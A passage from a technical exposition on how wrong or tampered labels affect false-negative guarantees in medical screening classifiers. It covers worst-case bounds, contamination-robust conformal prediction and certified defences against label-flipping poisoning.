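The marks in this experiment were wrong at random, so they made the model look worse than it was. Suppose instead that another language model had written the answer key, and had made half of the same mistakes as the tested model and no others. If the tested model were wrong on 12% of the questions it answered, its error rate measured against the key would be 6%. With enough calibration questions, calibration would accept the threshold as meeting a 10% limit, even though the true error rate was 12%.

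In another experiment, Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of splits when they judged difficulty by the model's own confidence, and in 31% when they used a different model's confidence. A labeller who overlooks subtle disease creates the same kind of mismatch between calibration and use, because the cases labelled diseased are easier than the diseased cases the programme will receive.

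Labels that come from a model raise the same concern. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to give doctors a set of treatments that should contain the best one for each patient. Each patient's outcome is known only for the treatment they received, so the researchers estimate the best treatment from a model of outcomes, and its errors carry over into the labels. They add controlled randomness to help restore coverage, which they acknowledge is difficult to guarantee in this setting. If the same patient characteristics cause errors in both the outcome model and the model that ranks treatments, the estimated labels will agree with the ranking too often and the sets will be too small.

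The corrections by Penso and colleagues don't cover such errors, because they assume the noisy label is independent of the image given the true class. The coverage formula with $\Delta_k$ does cover them, but a developer can't calculate $\Delta_k$ from noisy labels when the errors depend on the features in an unknown way. Estimating it requires a random sample of people with both true and noisy labels. Prediction-powered inference uses the same kind of sample to correct a threshold.

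## Limits that hold for any pattern of wrong labels

The corrections in the previous sections depend on an assumption about which labels are wrong, usually that the errors within each class are unrelated to the features. A developer who can't defend that assumption but knows that errors are rare can still calculate how high the true FNR would be if the errors fell in the worst possible places. This gives an upper limit that holds whether the errors come from overlooked subtle disease or deliberate tampering, but for a rare disease the limit is often too high to be useful.

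### The highest possible false-negative rate

Let $q$ be the share of all people who are labelled diseased, and $u$ the share who are labelled diseased but classified as healthy. The measured FNR is $u/q$. Suppose at most a share $e$ of all labels is wrong.

Wrong labels can hide a high FNR in two ways. Some people whom the classifier passed may be diseased although their label is "healthy", which adds missed cases. Some people whom it flagged may be healthy although their label is "diseased", which removes cases it seemed to catch. If these errors make up shares $y$ and $z$ of all labels, the true FNR is

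$$\frac{u+y}{q+y-z},\qquad y+z\le e .$$

As long as the classifier catches more cases than it misses, an extra missed case raises this ratio more than the loss of a caught one. The worst pattern therefore has $y=e$ and $z=0$, which gives

$$\mathrm{FNR}\le\frac{u+e}{q+e}\qquad\text{if } e<q-2u .$$

The true FNR can exceed 50% if $e$ is larger than $q-2u$, and it can reach 100% if $e$ is at least $q-u$.

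Suppose that 1% of people are labelled diseased and the classifier passes 5% of them, so $u$ is 0.05%. In a population of 100,000, these are the possible values of the true FNR:

| Wrong labels, at most | Share of all labels | Lowest true FNR | Highest true FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0% | 13.6% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 0% | 36.7% |

Even when 99.5% of the labels are right, a measured false-negative rate of 5% may really be 37%. This can happen because 500 of the 100,000 people are labeled wrongly, and only 1,000 are labeled "diseased".

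Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. Even a classifier that flags everyone labelled diseased has a worst-case FNR of $e/(q+e)$, which stays within 5% only if $e$ is below about 0.053% of all labels, or 52 people in 100,000. The X-ray readers in the earlier examples mislabel 3.8% of people in the clinic and 2.2% in the community, far above the limits of about 0.5% and 0.15% that the same calculation gives for those settings.

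An audit could in principle establish a small enough $e$, but the developer would have to check the labels of about 5,700 randomly chosen people and find no errors. About 57 of those people would have the disease, almost the 59 that the umbrella algorithm needs, so a developer who can do the audit might as well set the threshold on verified cases.

Knowing something about each kind of label error narrows the range. Suppose the labels come from a reference test that finds 90% of diseased people and never gives a false positive. If the classifier's measured FNR is 5%, its true FNR is between 4.5% and 14.5%, depending on how many of the diseased people missed by the reference test it also misses. If it misses at least half of them, the range is 9.5% to 14.5%, so the measured rate is too low. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) computes bounds of this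 kind for diagnostic tests, including an upper bound on sensitivity that follows from the same assumption about shared misses. Apparent sensitivity was too high at every reference sensitivity below 100% that the paper considered.

### Random opportunities and chosen targets

The worst case requires errors to fall on particular people. In Diochnos's definition of malicious classification noise, an adversary can change only randomly selected labels, and this restriction greatly affects the FNR.

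If each label is selected with probability $\eta$, then in any large group at most a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong. The diseased people whom the classifier passes therefore make up at most $u/(1-\eta)$ of the population. If the classifier flags a share $F$ of everyone, the diseased people among them make up at least $(q-u-\eta F)/(1-\eta)$. Together these give

$$\mathrm{FNR}\le\frac{u}{q-\eta F}.$$

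In the example above, with $\eta=0.5\%$ and a classifier that flags 10% of people, the true FNR is at most 5.3%. When an adversary could choose which cases to mislabel, the same share of wrong labels allowed a true FNR as high as 36.7%. An honest radiologist who overlooks faint disease is closer to the adversarial case, because the radiologist's errors concentrate on people the classifier is also likely to miss.

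False "diseased" labels are much less dangerous than hidden cases, whatever their pattern. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, study calibration data in which a share $\varepsilon$ comes from an arbitrary other distribution and the rest is a fair sample of the right one. Their coverage bound implies that a threshold calibrated to an average FNR of $\alpha$ on such data has a true average FNR of at most $\alpha/(1-\varepsilon)$. For a group labelled diseased with purity $m_0$, $\varepsilon$ is $1-m_0$, so the bound is $\alpha/m_0$. With a 5% limit, the true average FNR could therefore reach at most 6.1% in the clinic and 17% in the community, even if every healthy person in the group looked severely ill. The bound fails if the labeller has overlooked subtle cases, because the truly diseased people in the group are then not a fair sample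 of all diseased people. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) extends the analysis to contaminated training data, for methods that predict numbers.

An adversary who can replace whole examples is harder to resist. Kearns and Li's limit puts the tolerable corruption rate just below the error rate the developer wants. This limit comes from rare types of case. Once false examples of a rare type are as common as genuine ones, no amount of data can show which label is right. For a type that makes up 1% of the population, this happens when about 1% of the examples are corrupt. A rare disease is one such type, and if 1% of people have it, a classifier that passes everyone has an overall error rate of 1%.

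### Setting a threshold when a few labels may be wrong

A developer can also build the allowance for wrong labels into the threshold. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) does this for conformal prediction, using the most cautious threshold that would be needed if any set of up to $k$ calibration labels were wrong. If no more than $k$ labels are wrong, the correct labelling is among the cases covered, so the resulting prediction sets contain the true label with at least the target probability.

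The tests used CIFAR-10 with calibration sets of only 100 to 150 images. Deliberately changing one label reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two reduced it to 85.9%. The cautious thresholds kept coverage at about 90% in both cases. On clean data, they increased the average prediction set from 1.41 classes to 1.58 for $k=1$ and 1.62 for $k=2$.

This guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is too weak for screening, but the same idea gives a limit on the FNR when combined with the umbrella algorithm. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 held-out people are labelled diseased, and at most $k$ of the 100,000 labels are wrong. At any threshold, the number of diseased people missed in this sample is at most the number of apparent misses plus $k$. The developer can therefore use the highest threshold at which that sum is no more than the umbrella algorithm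 would allow among $1{,}000+k$ diseased cases. For a 5% limit and a 5% tolerance, this gives:

| Wrong labels allowed for, $k$ | Apparent misses permitted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38 |
| 10 | 28 |
| 20 | 19 |
| 30 | 9 |
| 40 | 0 |

With more than 40 wrong labels, no useful threshold has a guarantee. With 40 or fewer, the violation rate is at most 5% for any pattern of errors. This holds in a finite sample and without a noise model, but the held-out people must be a random sample of the population. The $k$ errors may be anywhere among them, not only among the 1,000 people labelled "diseased", so knowing that those 1,000 labels are nearly all right isn't enough.

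The score must also be independent of the held-out people. Tampering with the training labels doesn't by itself break this condition, but an adversary who knows the calibration data could influence training so that the classifier does better on those cases than on new ones (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024, *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*). A developer who suspects tampering should keep the calibration data secret from anyone who can alter the training data.

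Some systems keep adjusting their threshold after deployment, using feedback on whether past prediction sets were right. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) show in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* that false feedback can severely degrade these systems' long-run guarantee. They propose either filtering out feedback that doesn't fit how the threshold should behave or compensating for the corruption.

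### Certificates for changed training labels

Other methods certify individual predictions. A certificate gives a number $r$ such that changing any $r$ training labels would not change the prediction.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates by adding noise on purpose. In principle, the developer makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with probability $\eta$, trains a model on every copy and lets the models vote. If a share $p$ of them agree on a person, the majority decision can't change as long as

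$$r\le\frac{-\log\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)}{2(1-2\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}} .$$

The formula works because a few changed labels make little difference to a dataset that already contains a lot of random noise. If 99.9% of the models agree, the certificate covers 34 changes at $\eta=40\%$ but only one at $\eta=10\%$. However, models trained with 40% noise are less likely to agree. A calculation that takes more computing time roughly doubles the number of certified changes.

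Training all those models would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier on features learned without the labels. Each prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them bound the vote without training any copies. Changing 23 labels in a training set of 1,800 dog and fish photographs was enough to alter more than 99% of an ordinary classifier's predictions. The smoothed classifier was both correct and certified against that many changes on 81.3% of the test photographs. In a test of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, certification lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5%.

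Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into separate parts, train one model on each and take a vote. They assign cases to parts without looking at the labels, so each changed label affects only one model. If 700 of 1,000 models flag a person and ties count as flags, it would take at least 201 changed labels to reverse the decision. The models can share features learned from all the images without labels, which keeps them fairly accurate even though each has few labels to learn from. Results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, show the trade-off:

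| Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Label changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

The method of Rosenfeld and colleagues certified half of the same test images against 175 changes. If the adversary can also add or remove images, the shared features are no longer safe. In that case, accuracy with 50 parts fell to 70.2%, and the certificate for half the images covered 9 additions or removals.

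Levine and Feizi assume that a single changed label can reverse a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many changes each model can withstand. They use a theory of infinitely wide neural networks, whose predictions are also weighted sums of the training labels. With one type of network on CIFAR-10, heavier splitting lowered the median certificate from 219 changes with 10 parts to 173 with 1,000. Both are below Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from a different type of model and a slightly different way of counting. Without any splitting, the new method certified some predictions against 1,000 changes, or 2% of the labels. Under their assumption, Levine and Feizi can't certify a prediction against more than 500 changes with 1,000 parts. For networks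 of finite width, the new certificates are only approximate.

More recent work covers other kinds of tampering. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) gives certificates for classifiers that tell 1s from 7s when an adversary may alter both the images and the labels of up to 3.5% of training examples. In one test, with 2% of the examples altered, it certified a little over 45% of test images, which is less than the roughly 50% that always answering "1" would get right. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers networks that classify linked items when someone may have changed the labels or the links.

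### Prediction sets under changed training and calibration data

Scholten and Günnemann apply splitting and voting to conformal prediction. To handle changes to the calibration data, they split the calibration cases into $k_c$ parts, compute a prediction set from each part, and keep a class only if enough of the sets contain it. To handle changes to the training data, they train separate models on parts of the training set and use the models' votes to compute the conformal score.

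In their CIFAR-10 test with 22 calibration parts and a 90% target, a class had to appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets to enter the final set. Changing one calibration case can affect only one of the 22 sets, so four changes can't remove a class that all 22 contain, but five might. More than 93% of the final sets were safe from losing a class after four changes. Empty sets inflate this figure, because they count as safe when they have no class to lose. The average final set contained 0.94 classes, so at least 6% were empty.

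| What the adversary may change | Coverage on clean data | Average set size | Sets certain to lose no class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 calibration cases | 90.2% | 0.94 | over 93% |
| 4 training cases | 90.7% | 3.18 | over 34% |
| 3 of each | 92% | 3.41 | over 31% |

Protecting against changes to the training data more than tripled the size of the prediction sets, and most sets still had no certificate. In a two-class screening programme, large sets would give many people both labels, and those people would need a human reader.

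The paper's proof that the sets keep their target coverage on clean data also has a gap, because it treats the 22 sets as independent. All of them concern the same new case, and a case that is hard for one is hard for the others. With nine calibration cases in each part, the smallest number the method permits at a 90% target, and scores without ties, the final set would contain the true label only about 84% of the time. The parts in the experiment averaged about 45 cases, and the observed coverage was close to 90%. A developer with few diseased cases should check coverage on separate verified cases before relying on it.

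### Stable predictions can still miss cases

Most of these certificates guarantee only that a prediction or prediction set won't change, even if it is wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a constant classifier is infinitely robust. A classifier that called everyone healthy would give the same predictions however many training labels were changed, and its FNR would be 100%. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but it averages over all classes and relies on correct test labels. A developer with verified diseased cases can measure the finished classifier's FNR on them directly, however bad its training labels were.

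The certified numbers are also small compared with ordinary labelling errors. Levine and Feizi's 392 changes are 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 labels, whereas the X-ray readers get 2.2% to 3.8% wrong. But the certificates are pessimistic in that they allow an adversary to change a different set of labels for every test case.

Splitting the data is a particular problem for rare diseases. If 1% of 50,000 training cases are labelled diseased and the developer makes 1,000 parts, each part has 50 cases, and about 60% of the parts contain no case labelled diseased. Nothing in those parts would train a model to flag anyone, so a majority vote could label everyone healthy.

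Scoring each person by the share of models that flag them, instead of taking a majority vote, avoids this problem and makes it possible to use stability to limit the FNR. Suppose the developer sets a threshold using verified cases and later retrains the models after someone has altered up to 20 training labels. If the training procedure is otherwise identical, 20 changes among 1,000 models can lower anyone's score by at most 2 percentage points. With the threshold lowered by 2 points, the retrained classifier therefore catches everyone the original would have caught, so its FNR is no higher. The lower threshold also produces extra false alarms from people whose scores lie just below the old one.
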